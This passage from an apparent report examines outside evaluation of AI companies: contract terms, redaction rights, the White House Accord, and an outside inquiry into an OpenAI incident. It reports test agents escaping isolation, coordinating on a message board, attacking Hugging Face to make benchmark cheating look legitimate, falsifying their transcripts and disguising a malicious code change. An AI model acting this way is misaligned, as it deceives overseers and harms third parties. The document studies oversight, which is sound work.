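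METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and increased its use of outside security consultants. Evaluators can also cause incidents themselves. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces a publicly reported incident to a scenario in one of its own test environments. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford protections like METR's, which strengthens the case for enclaves, because hackers cannot steal a model's weights from an evaluator that never receives them.

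## The terms on which companies admit outside evaluators

Companies use contracts to address the risk that an evaluator will repeat what an engineer said. An enclave can't prevent that, though it can stop the evaluator from copying a model's weights. The contract also settles what the evaluator may study, which documents and people it may consult, who pays, and who approves the report.

Until recently, most of these contracts covered short tests of a nearly finished model. In 2024 METR had only "informal" pilot arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and no formal promise of access, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

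In September 2026 two companies promised evaluators much more access. In embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work inside the developer's premises or systems for a period, so they can watch a model during training and see how staff make decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt employee-like access too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes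 Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei compared these evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a bank, chooses whether to admit its evaluators and helps write the terms.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess alignment, with access comparable to an employee's. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details are still open.

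Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run and was also talking to METR about similar work that METR would fund itself. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Either company can also work with others, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

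On November 16, OpenAI announced that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of their research teams. A company has good reason to vet people who will see an unreleased model, and the EU Code of Practice allows background checks for the same purpose. Approving individuals also lets a company quietly keep out a known critic, unless the contract limits the grounds for refusal.

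OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. METR is funded by donations, although companies have given it access and tokens. An evaluator whose fee does not depend on its findings may still hope for another contract, which is one reason the independence of evaluators needs separate scrutiny.

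Companies have also discussed a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. If the rule applied only to individual researchers, an evaluation organisation could send different people to each company. If it applied to organisations, it would be much harder to compare companies on similar evidence.

### Scope and access

The contract's scope clause can matter more than its access clause. A company can avoid a subject by leaving it out of the agreed scope, without having to refuse any request.

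OpenAI's first assessment with METR covers one training run, the company's largest to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, query saved versions of the model, and read records of the model's attempts and of what the monitors flagged. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms at length.

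METR had asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. Its October proposal for an alignment assessment described a broad survey of misalignment at a company, and METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents. METR wrote that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reported that this includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than this.

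METR's wording is better than Altman's because "employee-like" is vague. A recruiter and a head of training both work for OpenAI but see very different things. Under METR's wording, the evaluator should see what an employee would need to answer the same question.

Starting with the largest training run is reasonable, since that is a likely place for a model to learn bad behavior. But METR will not be able to tell from one run whether its findings are typical of OpenAI's models or whether something worse happened in a smaller run.

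Apollo Research has a wider brief, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not bring out such subversion
- models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. It can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

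Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two organizations plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI's description supports that view.

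None of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi also points out. Amodei had put this first among the duties of embedded evaluators. Someone who studies a model's training closely could still miss that the company had skipped a review it had promised.

Restrictions on talking to staff drew the most complaints. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. It also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule makes it hard for a worried engineer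 to raise a concern privately. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic let METR contact its staff privately.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described seeing outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. These statements may all be true, but they do not describe the employee-like access Altman promised.

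Limited terms can still produce useful work. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review its system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers were accompanied by staff on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. It also reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified this.

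Some conditions concern the safety of the tests. On August 3, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI's response included monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These requirements are sensible because evaluators deliberately run dangerous tests, but the power to stop a test needs limits, or a company could use it when the results look bad.

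### Who approves the text

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. One contract allows a tester to use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, the tester discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI gives written approval before publication.

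OpenAI's contract with testers defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A tester's own findings about an unreleased model are therefore OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential, which helps explain why outsiders seldom know what an evaluator has agreed to.

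Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model hides its mistakes in 12 runs out of 200. The tester cannot publish this figure unless OpenAI agrees. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish results from a version that OpenAI has released to the public, so a tester with that clause could repeat the experiment after release and publish the second result. If OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, the tester has no public version to test. The same excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, which is a long time in this field, except for trade secrets.

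METR accepted similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that had become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

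METR still called the evaluation an excellent step forward and thought it reasonable for a company to check a report for trade secrets. But METR had concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and an informal understanding is easier to keep after a mild finding like that than after a finding that the model is unsafe.

METR had already obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies would start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR describes how the process worked:

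1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report.
5. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information they supplied.

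No company had the right to approve the public report. Each company controlled its own information, and METR decided what to conclude from the evidence and how to word its conclusions.

### Redactions and conversations with staff

A company without a veto can still weaken a report by removing evidence from it. Companies in the Frontier Risk Report could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark all of these removals.

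METR also says that it contested relatively few redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Better contracts alone would not remove the pressure to maintain good relations, because METR would still want the companies to take part next time.

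METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so a reader of such a summary cannot know how much the company removed. METR's terms at Anthropic that autumn were better on this point, since METR could at least say that redaction had taken place.

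Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI goes further. Apollo will publish two reports, each describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Amodei had promised much the same rule for Anthropic in September.

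The rule against redacting information for a bad motive is an improvement, but it will be difficult to enforce because a bad motive is hard to prove when the company also has a good one. A fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and embarrassing, and a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments. A neutral person who could read the passage and settle the argument would help more than a promise about motives.

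Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for instance, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found none, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

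The rule has some merit, because an employee can misremember or know only part of what happened. It works badly for decisions made in conversation and never written down, and without access to Slack, such decisions are harder to trace. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore important. Readers would learn something from a report with eight refusals, even if they never learned what the employees had said.

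### How either side can leave

The Frontier Risk Report allowed a company to withdraw, without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The project was a pilot with no template, and METR offered this "silent exit" partly to protect its working relationships. The published report covers four companies, and readers would not have known if a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left.

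Outsiders may never hear of an evaluation that ended early, because evaluators keep some of their work secret. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), even colleagues at METR may not know which developer has shared an unreleased model. In a later round, METR could solve most of this problem by publishing the list of participants at the start.

Evaluators can leave too, as Apollo Research did when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

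Short contracts also let a company that dislikes a report keep to every term and then not invite the evaluator back. Amodei promised ongoing access, but Apollo has four months of access at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks.

The main terms differ a good deal from one engagement to the next.

| Engagement | What the evaluator examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version with fewer restrictions, raw chains of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the whole text |
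| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models at four companies, and how the companies used and monitored them | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, to review the monitoring system | The public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions |
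| Faculty at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Models, safeguards and alignment, with access like an employee's | The rules on access and reporting were still unsettled at the announcement |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models could subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo needs confirmation of what employees say |
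| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The restriction on Transluce is particularly unfortunate because the public has no other way to test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and so needs those results most.

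### The dispute over publication

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence", though it also wanted companies to be able to protect sensitive information. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

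The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They considered having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, as OpenAI had done during the summer review. That would help stop leaks, but employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

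Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A right to approve reports is a form of editorial control, even if temporary, and Amodei had made no exception for new evaluators. If Faculty counts as one, the restriction applies to the first firm Anthropic chose. OpenAI's denial fits the terms Apollo Research announced in November, but fits less well with METR's June agreement or the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, which required written approval before publication. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

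Researchers had already set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter, released on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. The letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be safe from retaliation. They should also be "meaningfully independent", which the letter spells out, in AFP's account, as three rules:

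- no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator
- the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such companies
- no payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds

OpenAI's stated policy on pay meets the third rule, and Apollo's terms give the evaluator some control over its findings. Companies are still far from meeting the demand for broad access. Protection from retaliation may be the hardest to write into a contract, because companies control the access that evaluators depend on. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

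### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to independent evaluation in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives signed with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

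The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
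4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The Accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how to test, what to report or whether to publish anything. Nor does it specify what the board must do about a serious finding. A company could choose its own auditor, agree a narrow scope, keep the whole report private and still comply.

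The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and on December 3 they agreed on dates with the White House, which now listed SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates are voluntary too and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

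The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors normally check a company against an established standard, but here each company will write its own. The auditors could still help in January by objecting to weak standards, if their contracts allow it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Some of the work fits the third layer better than the rest. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it, which is close to what the Accord describes. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring would fit best, but the two organizations have not yet agreed on its scope. Goodfire's help with debugging has little to do with checking controls.

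The Accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law eventually. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also proposed making them one of five elements of federal legislation. The pending FRONTIER Act does not go that far, but its rules for annual audits would set by law several terms that companies now negotiate privately, such as auditors' pay and what happens to their reports.

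## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face under terms that OpenAI had largely set. OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data, and their published report records what they could conclude after each visit. This gives readers a rare chance to see how the terms of access shaped the findings.

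### The incident

OpenAI was testing its models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and tried to cut the agents off from the internet and one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. California officials later decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

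### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, joined them as a contractor. The two nonprofits also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer, separately from this investigation.

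On July 29 they agreed to spend two days on OpenAI's premises and answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

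OpenAI asked for the last question, which is a fair one, and the investigators answered yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. But the investigation's terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the investigators could examine the benchmark's share of the blame but not that of OpenAI's training.

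OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software system involved on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The terms ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the extent of the security breach.

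METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also let them use a model without its cybersecurity filters, which had been interfering with their work. Without this help, an investigator with the same records might have read only a small part of them.

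The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from repeating the test under different conditions to see what triggered the behaviour.

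OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They were allowed to tell readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The reviewers who examined OpenAI's monitoring that summer were not allowed to say this.

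### What each visit changed

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

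OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were not a representative sample of the agents involved. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were. On August 3 they proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the broader set would take substantial extra time to assemble.

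During their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators estimated how much agent activity was missing from their transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25%. Allowing for some it had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

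OpenAI then agreed to provide most of the data the investigators wanted. For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time, a transcript qualified if it mentioned the message board and fell within the right dates. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts. They took another random sample of 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent whose transcript they held. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

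On the second visit, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. On the third, fuller data let them see who had written and read each message, and they could work out how hundreds of agents had divided up long projects. They also discovered that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and they found it only by following up on that search, so the extra days may have mattered as much as the extra data.

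If the inquiry had ended after the two planned days, the public report would probably have been much more tentative, with no mention of successful falsification. The investigators' persistence helped prevent that, as did OpenAI's willingness to invite them back, which the original terms did not require.

### Missing and falsified records

Even the final dataset had gaps. Many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset and wiped the recent record. Agents also communicated in places the dataset didn't cover, though the investigators think this was a small share of the traffic.

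At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no trace in a transcript. They also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, although agents had enough access to change it by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it.

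### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could check only part of the resulting analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the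 first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. They also warned that reading about agents working together might have made the AI analysts more likely to do the same. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, concludes that using AI to counter a rogue AI had been tested in practice and had fallen short. That is too harsh on the inquiry, which could not have covered so much data in the time without AI. The concern is still valid, because the method would be least reliable if the analysts shared the aims of the agents they were studying, which is the case that matters most. A model from another developer could have checked a sample, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

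### What the inquiry left out

The day before the investigators agreed to the terms, METR published a post on the questions such an inquiry should answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the post. METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, they could remove parts of the training data and see how a model's behaviour changed. METR thought that a full investigation might take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

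By that standard, the OpenAI inquiry was a good first stage. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, August 26, covers much of what the outside investigators had to leave out.

| What METR wanted an inquiry to establish | METR and Redwood's inquiry | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | Covered, mainly for July 7 to 13 | Covered, from May to July |
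| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Excluded | Describes earlier incidents and a review of training records |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded | Reports that product safeguards greatly reduced the behaviour in early tests |
| How training produced the behaviour | Excluded | Finds that training had rewarded some cheating and probing of systems |
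| Whether the remedies would work | Excluded | Describes the remedies |

OpenAI's report shows how much the choice of questions mattered. According to OpenAI, agents had reached the internet by May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on July 5 showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of a system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

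Both alerts fell within the dates OpenAI had set for the outside inquiry. But all seven questions were about the agents and the benchmark, so the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but the public has only the company's account of why they did not.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. This motive is more troubling than stealing answers, because the agents were trying to make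 their cheating look legitimate.

OpenAI's report states that no tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. The investigators could not determine whether they do, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

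Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators described the instructions, which told each agent to use only a specified weakness in its target, but readers cannot check the wording.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and most of the limits, supplied all the transcripts and could remove evidence from the published report. In a letter to Sam Altman, Representative Greg Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access (Casar, 2026). Casar had asked OpenAI to release its logs, and the company had cited the inquiry as part of its response. But several of his questions fell outside the investigators' terms, such as how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet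 access and how the company had classified them under its safety policy.

The dates drew more criticism in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that, in a separate episode, OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently not disclosed. The investigators' terms excluded the question of whether the July incident was part of a pattern, though they might not have found the message board even with a wider remit.

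Wijk and colleagues reply that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable. They praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the inquiry an excellent precedent. They also admit that they considered METR's relationship with OpenAI and the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

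The findings deserve considerable trust because they contradict OpenAI's account of the agents' motive and because the investigators showed how they had tested whether their data were complete. The investigators were much less independent in deciding what to investigate. The inquiry is an encouraging precedent if other companies copy the third visit, but less so if they copy the original terms.

### The comparison with air accidents

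After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence whether or not the airline agrees. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena propose a similar federal body for serious AI incidents. They note that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and that the board can question employees and hire outside experts. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so with the company's consent.

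The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only after clearly defined events and would have to keep to the incident in question. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would lead so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

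Such powers would have removed some of the inquiry's limits. Investigators could have questioned the staff who handled the June and July alerts, and perhaps required OpenAI to let them run the main model under supervision. A duty to preserve evidence could also have protected the remaining records as soon as OpenAI discovered its role, nine days before the outside investigators arrived. It could not have recovered records the resets had already wiped, and government investigators would still have needed AI to read the transcripts.

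California's attorney general has since used a subpoena and a lawsuit to seek evidence from OpenAI. But a prosecutor mainly tries to establish whether a company broke the law, while an accident investigator tries to find out what went wrong so that others can prevent it. Arnold and Llerena argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI accidents.

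## Researchers and employees who act without a company's permission

Everyone outside OpenAI who examined its July incident needed the company's consent. Researchers who test a released model as ordinary customers can sometimes reveal information without a company's consent, and so can employees who know things their company has not published. Companies still have some power over both groups because they can close a researcher's account or sue an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

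### What the terms of service forbid

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, which forbid certain uses. Researchers who test a model's safeguards usually have to ask for something the terms forbid. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email, they have to request one. Red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find its flaws, therefore often breaks the terms, whatever the motive.

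*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered attempts to get past safeguards. Other clauses affected research that involved no attack. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions, a common subject in psychology. OpenAI prohibited national security uses without its approval, but the researchers found no direct way to ask for it.

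*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described OpenAI's enforcement of these rules as often lax, but reported that some researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist whose tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator was plagiarising existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has also blocked their credit card and email address.

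The number of banned accounts has since risen from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover all users, and nobody outside the company knows how many were researchers. But no company can examine millions of cases by hand, so a legitimate tester can easily be banned.

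Researchers who buy access through a reseller may still need permission. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* requires customers to get approval before they attack any model the company resells, and warns that unapproved testing can get them banned from the whole platform.

Rate limits and cost also restrict what researchers can do. With an account limited to 500 queries a day, it would take 60 days to run the 30,000 queries needed to catch a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries, and the company might replace the model in the meantime. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that the expense of thorough testing keeps some researchers out, although some developers offer subsidised access.

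Researchers also risk a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who only writes prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. But the threat is real enough to worry a university's lawyers, because OpenAI has accused The New York Times of hacking its products to gather evidence for a copyright suit.

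### The safe-harbour proposal

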